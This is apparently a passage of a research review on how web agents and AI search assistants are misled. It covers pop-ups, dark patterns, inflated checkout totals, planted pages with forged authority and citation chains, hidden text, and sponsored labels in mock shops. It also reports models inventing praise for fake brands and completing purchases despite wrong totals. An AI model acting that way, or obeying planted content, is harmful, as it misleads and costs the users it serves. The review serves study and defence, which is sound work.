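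In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested pop-ups by freezing an agent mid-task, just after an advert, survey or notification had appeared, and asking a model for the next action. The models received the pages as text. Another model then judged whether the action was sensible. In a check on 160 samples from across the benchmark, this judge agreed with people about 76% of the time.

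The pop-ups misled eleven of the thirteen models in about 2% of cases or fewer, and never misled GPT-4o. They misled Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15%. The two Claude models were among the stronger ones tested, and the researchers suggest that better perception may make a model slightly more responsive to irrelevant cues. This is a guess, since it rests on only two models from one company.

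These results were much better than those of earlier work with screenshots. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary pop-ups easily distracted agents that read images. Stöckl and Nitu cite another 2024 study, by Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang, in which agents clicked 86% of pop-ups designed to attack them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the format in which the model receives the page. In an accessibility tree, a pop-up is a few labelled lines, without the size and colour that make it stand out in a screenshot.

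### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is a page design that steers people into choices they did not intend. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an online shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns they could switch on or off. In one, the shop adds a warranty to the basket without asking. In another, a cookie notice has a large "Accept All Cookies" button but puts the option to refuse several clicks away.

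In the main test, six agents, all using GPT-4o, ran three times on each of 88 combinations of task and pattern. With a single pattern on the site, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. This figure counts accepting cookies as well as paying for an unwanted warranty, so it doesn't measure how often a user would lose money.

The average also hides large differences. The researchers recorded separately whether each agent finished its task and whether it fell for the pattern:

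| Agent | Finished, deceived | Failed, deceived | Finished, not deceived | Failed, not deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 46.2% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| Skyvern | 40.5% | 31.8% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| DoBrowser | 29.5% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 37.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7% | 25.8% | 12.9% | 55.7% |
| Agent-E | 8.3% | 3.8% | 21.6% | 66.3% |
| WebArena | 5.0% | 9.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% |

Agent-E and WebArena were rarely deceived, but this doesn't show that they are safe, because about two-thirds of their runs failed anyway. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which weaker agents had failed without being deceived. In most of them, the agent got stuck at an obstacle or gave up before it reached the trap. The agent avoided the trap on purpose in only a minority of the runs.

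Failure may not explain the whole gap, however. Among tasks that agents finished, Browser Use was deceived in 77% and Skyvern in 72%, compared with 28% for Agent-E and 22% for WebArena. The weaker agents may have finished mainly the easier tasks with fewer obstacles. The stronger agents may also finish more tasks partly because they click whatever lets them continue.

GPT-4o, which never fell for a pop-up in *MIRAGE-Bench*, was deceived 69% of the time when Ersoy and colleagues ran it inside Browser Use. The tests differ in several ways that could explain this. *MIRAGE-Bench* tests one decision about a pop-up that the agent can dismiss, whereas Ersoy and colleagues followed whole tasks and included traps that an agent falls into by doing nothing, such as leaving the warranty in the basket. The software around the model also matters. Of the three models they compared, GPT-4o was deceived most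 often in Skyvern and least often in Agent-E.

The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in three of the agents. On average across those agents, the patterns deceived Gemini 66% of the time, Claude 54% and GPT-4o 51%. The ideal outcome was to finish the task without being deceived. Claude achieved this more often than the other two models, but in only 24% of runs.

Adding screenshots to the text made two agents more likely to be deceived and one less likely, which only partly supports the idea that pop-ups are dangerous because of their images. All three agents finished fewer tasks with screenshots. Replacing the words on a pop-up's buttons with pictures of the words made some agents less likely to fall for it, since an agent has to understand the pop-up well enough to press the button, but these agents also failed more tasks.

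Some wrong clicks had little to do with persuasion. Browser Use ignored a political advert asking for donations when the advert was the only pattern on the page, but clicked "donate now" when three pop-up windows were added. Browser Use can click things behind an open window, and the recording shows it opening several windows without a clear plan. An advertiser could not tell from a purchase made this way whether the advert had worked.

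Warnings helped only a little. In a small test on two tasks, agents told how to avoid the specific pattern still fell for it 43% of the time.

### Deceptive shops

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested newer models and concentrated on shopping. Their software, WebDecept, alters a simulated shop while the agent is using it. It can add:

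- a pop-up or banner with a fixed message
- a pop-up or banner with a message that a language model writes to suit the user's goal
- a changed link that leads to a different page or site
- an item in the basket that nobody chose, such as a donation
- a total at the checkout that is 20% higher than it should be

Each of five models attempted 45 shopping tasks under all seven conditions, using both screenshots and the accessibility tree. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if the agent used a deceptive element or went to the checkout with an unwanted item or a wrong total. They calculated the rate of unsafe actions only from runs that reached the deception, so that agents that gave up earlier were not counted as safe.

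GPT-5.1 largely resisted pop-ups and banners, while GPT-4o often clicked misleading pop-ups when the prompt contained only a general warning. But GPT-5.1 consistently missed changed links and inflated totals, even when it was instructed to check that the total equalled the price of the items plus shipping and tax, minus discounts, and to stop if it did not. With only the general warning, it completed 59% of the tasks with an inflated total, the highest completion rate of any model, but overpaid.

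The agent can detect an inflated total by adding up a few numbers on the page, and no distraction is involved. GPT-5.1 either did not add them up or went ahead despite the result. Shi and colleagues suspect it prioritised finishing the task over caution. The changed links are harder to detect because they look normal in a screenshot, and only the accessibility tree shows where they lead.

*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), which tests a method for protecting agents, points out that WebDecept specifies no safe way to finish a task once the agent meets a changed link or an inflated total. This weakens the scoring of both conditions, because an agent that spots the problem and stops hasn't bought what the user wanted. A high completion rate is therefore a bad sign when the total is inflated, although it is usually a good sign when the page shows a pop-up.

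### Colour, size and position

Ordinary page design can also influence an agent without deceiving it. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of single items on five real shopping, travel and news sites without changing their meaning. Across 48 variants and four agents, background contrast, size, position and the clarity of the item's card strongly affected what agents clicked. Font style, text colour and the sharpness of the item's picture made little difference.

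In these tests, an item's appearance gave the agent no information about its quality, so if a change in appearance changed the agent's choice, the agent had failed to ignore something irrelevant. A shop could use a product's appearance to promote it without making any false claims. Users would also find this difficult to detect, because every fact in the agent's explanation might be true. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* did not test larger agents, which may be less sensitive to layout.

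### Have newer models improved?

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, particularly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. WebDecept is the main exception, since it includes GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Its comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o suggests that newer models are better at ignoring obvious distractions, but it is weaker evidence that they are better at noticing what is wrong with a page.

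*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion, though it tested agents without adverts or pop-ups. The agents were given cases in which the first page suggested one decision and evidence on other pages often supported another. In one set, they judged refund and fraud disputes using a shop's internal records. GPT-5.1 visited 33% of the pages it needed and scored 32% for its decisions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro visited 51% and scored 54%. Qwen-3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 41%.

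Agents also tended to reach a relevant page and then miss the decisive fact on it. In the shop cases, hints about where to look increased the share of necessary pages they visited by 16 percentage points and their decision scores by about 11, so they could find more of the evidence but often did not look for it without hints.

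## Experiments with planted pages in search results

A planted page is one that someone publishes, or that researchers alter in an experiment, to make AI assistants recommend a chosen product. It is harder to deal with than a banner or pop-up because it looks like an ordinary review or buying guide and is relevant to the user's question, so even an assistant that ignored all irrelevant content would read it. Publishing such pages is a form of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing or placing web content so that AI assistants mention or recommend something.

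Two benchmarks from June 2026, FORGE and SearchGEO, measured how often planted pages fool AI models. Both found that many models can be fooled, but their results differ sharply on which ones.

### An invented brand on real pages

For *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) built FORGE after a Chinese television programme exposed firms that sell this service. They chose 225 types of product and service, 15 in each of 15 categories, from phones and skincare to restaurants in Shenzhen. For each type, they wrote a request in Chinese, such as "recommend the five screen protectors most worth buying". They ran each request through a live search in April 2026 and saved the first ten usable pages. For each request, every model received the same ten pages and could not search again.

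The researchers then identified the most prominent brand on each page. A language model and a set of rules proposed candidates, and a person made the final choice. In the standard test, the researchers replaced that brand on the top three pages with an invented one, such as "Lange phone", and left the address, the ranking and the rest of the text unchanged. They counted a model as fooled if its answer included the invented name.

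The controls show that the altered pages caused nearly all of these errors. None of the 275 answers written with the original pages contained an invented name, and only 5 of the 1,680 written without any pages did, all by coincidence. In four of those five, the "name" was a pair of Chinese characters that also occurs in ordinary phrases. Of the 1,154 answers counted as errors, 99% included the invented brand in the numbered list of recommendations, so models rarely mentioned it just to warn against it.

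With three altered pages, the rate at which models recommended the invented brand ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral-3R, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Larger models were not necessarily safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the brand in 40.4% of cases, three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. When a model recommended the brand, it ranked it first 57% of the time.

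The type of product mattered as much as the model. Planted names had an average success rate of 81.7% for restaurants and 22.8% for phones and computers. Luo and Chen attribute this to how well the models' training data covers the real brands. They asked six open-weight models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and measured how much the lists overlapped. Planted names succeeded less often in categories where the lists overlapped more (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories). A model trained on information about the main phone makers can compare an unfamiliar name with them, but it has much less information to use when choosing a noodle restaurant in Shenzhen.

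The restaurant figure is hard to interpret, however, because an altered page is a real page with real praise, and the only warning sign is a name the model doesn't recognise. New and small restaurants also have unfamiliar names, and people search the web partly to find them. An assistant that rejected every restaurant it didn't know would do very well in FORGE but be of little use. Some of the errors in the 81.7% may therefore have been unavoidable, even for a careful reader of those ten pages.

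### How many pages, and of what kind

Luo and Chen tested the effect of altering a single page on only the six open-weight models and 45 digital products. Altering the top-ranked page fooled the models in 2% to 27% of cases. Altering one lower page worked in 1% to 4% of cases on average, although one model reached 13% when the altered page was third. These are small numbers, since 2% of 45 products is one product. Three altered pages fooled the same models in 16% to 64% of cases, and ten fooled them in 44% to 100%.

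The researchers conclude that the first page a model reads dominates its recommendation. But at each rank they altered whichever page was already there instead of moving one page between ranks, so they were also comparing different kinds of page. User-generated content, which any account holder can publish without an editor's approval, made up 52.4% of the top-ranked pages but only about a quarter of those ranked second and third. A forum post that praises one brand may influence a model's recommendation more than a shop page that lists dozens, regardless of rank. Position probably matters too, because the results also changed when the researchers tried reordering the same pages as a remedy.

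In 74% of the searches, at least one of the top three pages came from a site where anyone can post, so someone who wants to plant a page doesn't need access to a newspaper's or manufacturer's website. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted every site they had not classified as commercial. It may also differ in other languages, since these were all Chinese searches for recommendations.

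Luo and Chen compared three kinds of planted content on 75 of the products, again using the top three pages. On average, replacing a brand name fooled the twelve models in 38% of cases, adding a promotional passage to an otherwise unchanged page in 25%, and replacing the whole text with an invented article in 78%. The added passage may have been least effective because the real brands were still on the page. It also mentioned the invented brand less often than the other two kinds of content, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

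### Reasoning and invented praise

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Luo and Chen ran two open-weight models on all 225 products with this feature on and off. Qwen3.5-9B recommended the invented brand in 56.9% of cases with reasoning on and 38.7% with it off. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the figures were 80.4% and 71.6%. The researchers conclude that reasoning about altered pages tends to lead a model to recommend the invented brand.

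The size of this effect is uncertain because the two models scored only 45.8% and 73.3% in the main test, which covered the same products and also had reasoning on. When the open-weight models mentioned the invented brand and then rejected it, their reasoning had a median length of about 8,000 characters, six times as long as when they recommended it.

A later benchmark found the opposite effect in two other models. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted invented brands among 72,039 real web pages and let agents search them. With reasoning turned on, Kimi-K3 was fooled in 38.1% of answers, down from 47.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B in 34.2%, down from 50.3%. Both models are newer than the two in FORGE, and both could look for more evidence. Reasoning may help only models that are capable enough to use it well, but neither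 study tested this.

Models fooled in FORGE sometimes added their own praise. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that technical forums often recommended the invented brand Langyu and that it had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro called Langyu the "king" of value and reputation and a frequent first choice in user forums. According to Luo and Chen, none of these claims appeared in the altered pages. The brand would seem widely recommended to a user, although the only basis for this was a changed name on three pages.

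Such phrases were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers where the assistant was fooled as in other answers. The type of product may explain part of the difference, because planted names succeeded most often with restaurants, and almost any restaurant recommendation mentions reputation.

### Forged authority, apparent consensus and citation chains

FORGE mostly tests whether a model notices a strange name. SearchGEO, from *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), tests whether signs of credibility can mislead a model. The researchers wrote 44 questions in English, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes, with 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They gave these to 13 models, which could search again before answering.

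The first search always returned saved Google results for the question, with planted pages replacing the top result or top three. Later searches could return planted pages again if they were closely related, while less closely related ones went to the live web and returned only real pages. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, each promoting an invented product, service or strategy, and people edited them to remove signs of their origin.

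The same model judged whether each answer endorsed a claim or product from a page, meaning that the assistant presented it as its own recommendation. A recommendation still counted if it came with a general caution such as "consult your doctor". In 572 answers based only on real pages, the judge reported one endorsement, which the researchers considered a mistake and corrected by hand.

The researchers compared several kinds of planted content:

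| Kind of planted content | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged authority: one source that appears to be an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Apparent consensus: three different types of source that agree without citing each other | 24.8% | 72.7% | 0% |
| Citation chain: a supposed authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% | 0% |
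| A search summary that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Hidden text with false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Hidden text with commands | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% |

Across all six kinds, the rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. These overall rates understate the risk from visible pages, because half of the cases used a mismatched summary or hidden text, which rarely worked.

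GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, but it was also tested, which could have biased the results in its favour. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers again, and the two models' verdicts matched in every case. They also had Claude rewrite some of the planted pages, which changed at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results.

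On most models, a citation chain worked at least as well as three apparently separate sources, even though the sources in a chain openly depend on one another and so add little to the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models recommend an unfamiliar product only when the sources show some sign of authority as well as agreement.

The researchers also varied the number of sources for Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one source from the apparent consensus, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single forged authority two or three times made little difference. The model apparently gave no extra weight to obvious copies, but it treated pages with different formats and authors as separate evidence even though they all came from the same campaign.

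Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the planted content by pointing out that it might be coordinated and answering from the other pages, but 8 of its 264 answers still shifted noticeably towards the planted claim without endorsing it. Across all the models, 15% of the answers that did not endorse a citation chain's claim shifted noticeably towards it, so counting only endorsements misses some of the influence.

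Models that searched more often did not always resist the planted claim better. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches per question and endorsed the claim in 9.1% of cases, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches and endorsed it in 0.8%. Chen and colleagues think the GPT models relied on what they already knew. If so, they would be easier to mislead on subjects they know little about, and a smaller test supports this. When asked which add-on to install for an AI agent, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented one in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended an invented one, but it also rejected some genuine software.

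### Why the benchmarks rank models differently

Four models took part in both benchmarks. In FORGE's main test, Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant of all twelve models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the more easily fooled. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3 Flash had the worst result and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the best. FORGE's additional tests explain much of this reversal:

| Share of fooled answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
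|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, Chinese, replaced names | 49.8% | 13.3% | 40.4% | 51.6% |
| FORGE, Chinese, invented articles | 24% | 56% | 99% | 85% |
| FORGE, English phones, replaced names | 30% | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| FORGE, English skincare, replaced names | 30% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| SearchGEO, all kinds | 0.0% | 31.4% | 21.2% | 9.1% |
| SearchGEO, apparent consensus | 0.0% | 72.7% | 52.3% | 9.1% |

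Luo and Chen repeated their standard test with English pages on phones, skincare and restaurants in San Francisco. They emphasise that eight of the twelve models stayed within 10 percentage points of their Chinese results. But Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 7% to 70% on both phones and skincare. On those products, the two Gemini models did worst of the four and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best or tied for best, much as in SearchGEO.

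This is good evidence that FORGE's main ranking of models doesn't hold in English, but weaker evidence that language is the cause, because the products and pages changed too and each category had only ten products. Restaurants also didn't fit the pattern, with rates of 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 40% for Gemini 3 Flash on the English pages. SearchGEO had no questions about restaurants.

Which model was fooled more often also depended on the planted content within the Chinese test. On the same 75 products, replaced names fooled Gemini 3 Flash in 19% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 47%, while invented articles fooled Gemini 3 Flash in 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24%. An added promotional passage fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 7% of cases.

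Luo and Chen suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacts to the style of machine-written articles. That would fit with how often it flagged SearchGEO's planted pages as suspicious, since a model wrote all of them. A genuine page with one name changed would have no such style to react to. This is an inference, because neither benchmark varied writing style on its own.

These two differences can account for the reversed order, but neither brings Claude Sonnet 4.6 down to zero. Nobody tested the model on invented English articles with FORGE's products, a test that would show how much of the gap remains. The other possible explanations are less well supported.

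**Product type.** In FORGE, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate clearly depended on the subject, ranging from 13% for hotels to 100% for restaurants. SearchGEO's questions often concern health, money or legal rights, where the model may already know the established answer and may also be more cautious. Neither benchmark tested the other's questions, so this explanation is also an inference.

Bi and colleagues tested directly whether an agent's freedom to search affects its endorsements, which neither FORGE nor SearchGEO did. They used Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. In one version, the agent could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open. In the other, it received the top pages from one search and had to answer. Both models endorsed invented brands less often when they could keep searching.

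However, freedom to search probably explains little of Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score. It made 2.3 searches per question in SearchGEO, and only about one question in eight led to a search of the live web. Agents often don't check claims even when they can. In Bi and colleagues' main test of ten models, among cases where agents with a standard prompt had seen the invented brand, only about 2% involved finding new evidence about it on a page the researchers hadn't planted.

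FORGE scored answers by whether they named the invented brand, while SearchGEO used a judge to look for endorsement. This difference should matter little, since nearly all the names in FORGE appeared as recommendations and SearchGEO also counted hedged recommendations. FORGE also asked for five products, so a model could add a doubtful choice at the end of the list. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the invented brand first in 30% of all its answers, so the length of the list can't be the main reason.

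### Why they disagree about rank

FORGE's single altered page rarely worked unless it was the top result. In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues placed three planted sources at the top, middle or bottom of the results given to Gemini 3 Flash and found no significant effect of rank. Planted sources that appeared to agree succeeded in 77% of cases at the top, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. Those that formed a citation chain succeeded in 69%, 64% and 65%, respectively.

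These results conflict less than they seem to. Luo and Chen tested one page at a time on six models, none of which was Gemini 3 Flash. Three sources that agree may be persuasive anywhere in the list, while a single page may need the top position. SearchGEO's test was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of position, with about 44 questions for each.

The wording of the pages may also matter. Some evidence comes from *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (July 2026) by Fractl, a marketing agency that sells tools for measuring how AI models treat brands. Fractl benefits if companies worry about this. It disclosed that interest and released its data.

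Fractl gave nine models six search results, each about a different company. Five of the companies were real competitors, and the sixth was either a small real company or an invented one. The sixth company's result was either a bland directory entry or a glowing review. When all six entries were equally bland, the models mostly copied the order of the results. A small real company's place in the answer matched its place in the results in 88% to 100% of the answers that listed it.

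A glowing review in last place moved the company up an average of 3.7 places in Claude Opus 4.8's answers and 1.9 in GPT-5.6's, but had little or no effect with two other models. For most models, rank seems to decide the order when the results are otherwise similar, but strong text can outweigh it. FORGE's altered pages kept their ordinary wording, while SearchGEO's planted sources were written to persuade. This could explain why rank mattered in only one of the two benchmarks. The comparison with Fractl is limited, however, because Fractl measured a company's place in the answer, while the benchmarks measured whether the invented product appeared at all.

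### An invented company among five real ones

Fractl's most widely reported result is how often models recommended invented companies, which had no website or customers. When the prompt introduced the search results as ones the model "may use", six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 56% to 65% of runs.

Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, was the most resistant. It left the invented company out of its list in 69% of runs and explained why each time. In one answer about a real company, it also warned that the praise came from a single review rather than independent sources. ConsumerAffairs reported in September 2026 that the model "consistently" identified the invented company as unverifiable, which is too strong because the model still listed the company in 31% of runs.

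The test was easy to fail because the question allowed eight names and the search results supplied only six, so a model could include the invented company without leaving out a real one. The high rates show that most models did not check whether a company existed, but not that they would choose the invented company over a real one.

Claude Fable 5's result also doesn't mean that recent models in general have solved the problem. In September 2026, Bi and colleagues published results for ten models whose agents could search freely. With a standard prompt, the models endorsed an invented brand in 27% to 69% of the cases in which the agent had seen it, depending on the model and on how convincing the planted pages were.

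The planted pages came in three versions: a bare claim, the same claim worked into a natural-looking guide or review, and a page with apparent support such as ratings and certificates. Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the invented brand in 30% of cases with the bare claim and 52% with the apparent support. For GPT-5.6-sol, the rates were 33% and 47%. On average, the models were worse at recognising the more elaborate pages as unreliable, though not every model became steadily easier to fool.

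### How often planted pages reach an assistant

In FORGE, SearchGEO and Fractl's test, the researchers put the planted pages into the search results themselves. Bi and colleagues let agents find them, but in a collection they had built. None of these designs can show how often a planted page reaches the top results in ordinary use, and a user's risk depends on that as well:

```
chance of a false recommendation = chance that a planted page reaches the model
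                                   × chance that the model then endorses it
```

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model endorses a planted product half the time. If planted pages reach it in one shopping question out of 1,000, it will mislead one user in 2,000. If they reach it in one question out of five, that rises to one user in ten. The share of user-generated pages in FORGE shows where someone could plant a page, but not how often anyone has.

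*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a first measurement of how often real assistants cite paid promotional articles. The researchers traced a Chinese network of accounts that publishes such articles for clients, and asked nine assistants the kinds of questions the articles were written to answer. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts they had identified, while the higher one includes any page that names the client, even if the coverage is genuine.

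Eight of the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories. Some of the clients might have been named even without the articles. Tang and colleagues also chose the questions because the network targets them, so planted pages probably make up a much smaller share of the results for an ordinary shopping question.

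## Experiments in simulated shops

On a real shopping site, sponsored products differ from the others in price, quality and position, so researchers can't isolate the effect of the sponsored label from purchase records. They build mock shops to separate these causes. In a mock shop, they can put the label on a randomly chosen product, hold everything else fixed or randomise it, and repeat the purchase thousands of times. If agents then buy labelled products less often, the label is the cause.

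The experiments with planted pages measured whether an invented product appeared in an answer. Experiments in mock shops usually give the agent ordinary products to choose from and measure how much a badge, a rating or a sentence of praise shifts its choice.

### Eight products in a grid

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built ACES, a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They copied Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and a prompt asking it to choose something that would suit a typical person. It can't open a product page or read a review, and it has to buy one of the eight products.

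For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, assigned the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" at random, and varied each product's price, rating and number of reviews. This gave them between 3,756 and 3,953 choices to analyse from each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for studying how people pick one option from several. It gives every product a score:

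```
score = position + labels
        + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews)
        + the product's own appeal

chance of being chosen = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score for all eight products)
```

The position term is one amount for the row plus another for the column, and each label adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Price and review count enter as logarithms, so going from £5 to £10 has the same effect as going from £50 to £100. Each product's appeal is a constant that covers what the researchers did not vary, such as the brand and the picture. The model includes a random element in every choice, so the agent sometimes buys a product with a lower score. The researchers fit the model by finding the amounts that best match what the agent bought.

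For Claude Sonnet 4, the sponsored label has a coefficient of −0.135. Suppose the model would otherwise choose a certain stapler 10% of the time. The stapler then has one part of the total, and the other seven products share nine parts. The label multiplies the stapler's part by e^(−0.135):

```
e^(−0.135)            ≈ 0.874
0.874 ÷ (0.874 + 9)   ≈ 0.0885
```

The chance falls from 10% to about 8.9%. The "Overall Pick" badge has a coefficient of 1.060, which raises a 10% chance to 24.3%. In the table below, the first three rows are reported by Allouah and colleagues, and the last three are calculated from their coefficients in the same way.

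| A product with a 10% chance, after this change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher and twice as many reviews | 19.5% | 29.8% | 21.2% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
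| The same move, with a sponsored label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

The penalty for the sponsored label is small, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it is barely distinguishable from zero. Given the standard error, the effect could be anywhere between almost no change and a fall to 7.8%.

It is also hard to call the penalty a mistake. The researchers assigned the labels in ACES at random, so the label carried no information about quality, but the agent had no way of knowing that. In real shops the label might mean something, although the evidence from restaurant adverts on Zomato suggested that diners were right to take it as a good sign. "Overall Pick" might also be informative on a real platform, which could base it on sales or returns. But the badge quadrupled Gemini 2.5 Flash's chance of buying a product, and an agent that responds so strongly depends heavily on whoever awards the badge. In the British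 experiment with 10,000 shoppers, a similar endorsement added less than two percentage points, though those shoppers also saw an inflated rating and fake reviews.

Ratings matter most to sellers who buy reviews. Fake reviews that raised a product's rating by 0.1 stars and doubled its review count would roughly double or triple its chance of being selected. The agents in ACES could not have detected the fakes because they saw only the totals, not the individual reviews.

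One part of ACES tests choices that have a right answer. The agent saw listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a worse-rated listing in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. When the only difference was that one listing was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 chose a more expensive listing about 9% of the time. Larger differences produced fewer errors.

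### What an advertiser buys

An advertiser pays for both a position and a label, and the position usually has a much larger effect. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a sponsored product from the bottom row to the top raises its chance of being chosen from 10% to about 25%. GPT-4.1 responds similarly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label cancels most of the gain. These figures assume, as the logit model does, that the label has the same effect in every position.

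So agents penalise products labelled "Sponsored" but favour the positions that advertisers pay for. A user who sees an assistant distrust labelled adverts could wrongly conclude that advertising doesn't affect it.

The best position for a product differs between agents. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. An earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had preferred the bottom row to the top, so a model update unrelated to shopping can change which sellers benefit. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference.

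Position may matter less when the agent can explore. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with field data on people. Like people, agents were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but the effect was smaller, and agents most often skipped the middle of the list. Position affected which product agents chose mainly when they were set to a lower reasoning effort. An ACES agent sees all eight products in one screenshot and can't look any further, so the layout may influence it more than it would on a longer visit.

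The ACES results also held when Allouah and colleagues replaced the designed page with a plain ranked list of product data without images. The agents still penalised the sponsored label, rewarded the badge and favoured certain ranks. The label is easy to read in this format. In a sample on a later poster from the same project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, each product has a true-or-false field for whether it is sponsored. On an ordinary page, extraction may drop the label, in which case the agent can't take it into account.

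The poster covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports that sponsored labels again lowered the chance of selection and platform promotion again raised it significantly, but it gives no coefficients for these models. The revised paper by Allouah and colleagues also describes the penalty for sponsored labels as consistent. It is therefore unclear whether newer models respond more or less strongly than the three in the table.

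### Agents and people in the same shop

Unlike ACES, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) included human shoppers. It used ABxLab, software that intercepts a shop's pages and changes them before the agent sees them. The agent finds two similar products open in two browser tabs, reads them as page code without pictures, and puts one in the basket. Sometimes one product has an extra sentence under its title, which the researchers call a nudge. One nudge describes the product as a best seller, and another as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site.

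The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. They also recruited 30 people, who made 50 choices each between the same pairs of products. The table gives the change in the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points, for the people and six of the models:

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |
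| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

On the ordinary product pairs, the only ones that people saw, nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than the people did. Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents' biases exceed those of people on every dimension they measured is therefore too strong for nudges. Most agents differ from people mainly in following ratings and prices more closely.

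The user had stated no preferences, so a slightly higher rating was a sensible reason to choose one of two similar products, and following it isn't necessarily a bias. The problem is that agents such as o3 treated a small difference as almost decisive. Cherep and colleagues cite research which found that ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality. Sellers can also buy a small difference in ratings more easily than a large one.

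The human figures are also uncertain, because the sample was only 30 people and only the nudge effect was statistically significant. A small effect of ratings is plausible, since an inflated rating in the British experiment raised the share of people who chose the worst product by about six percentage points.

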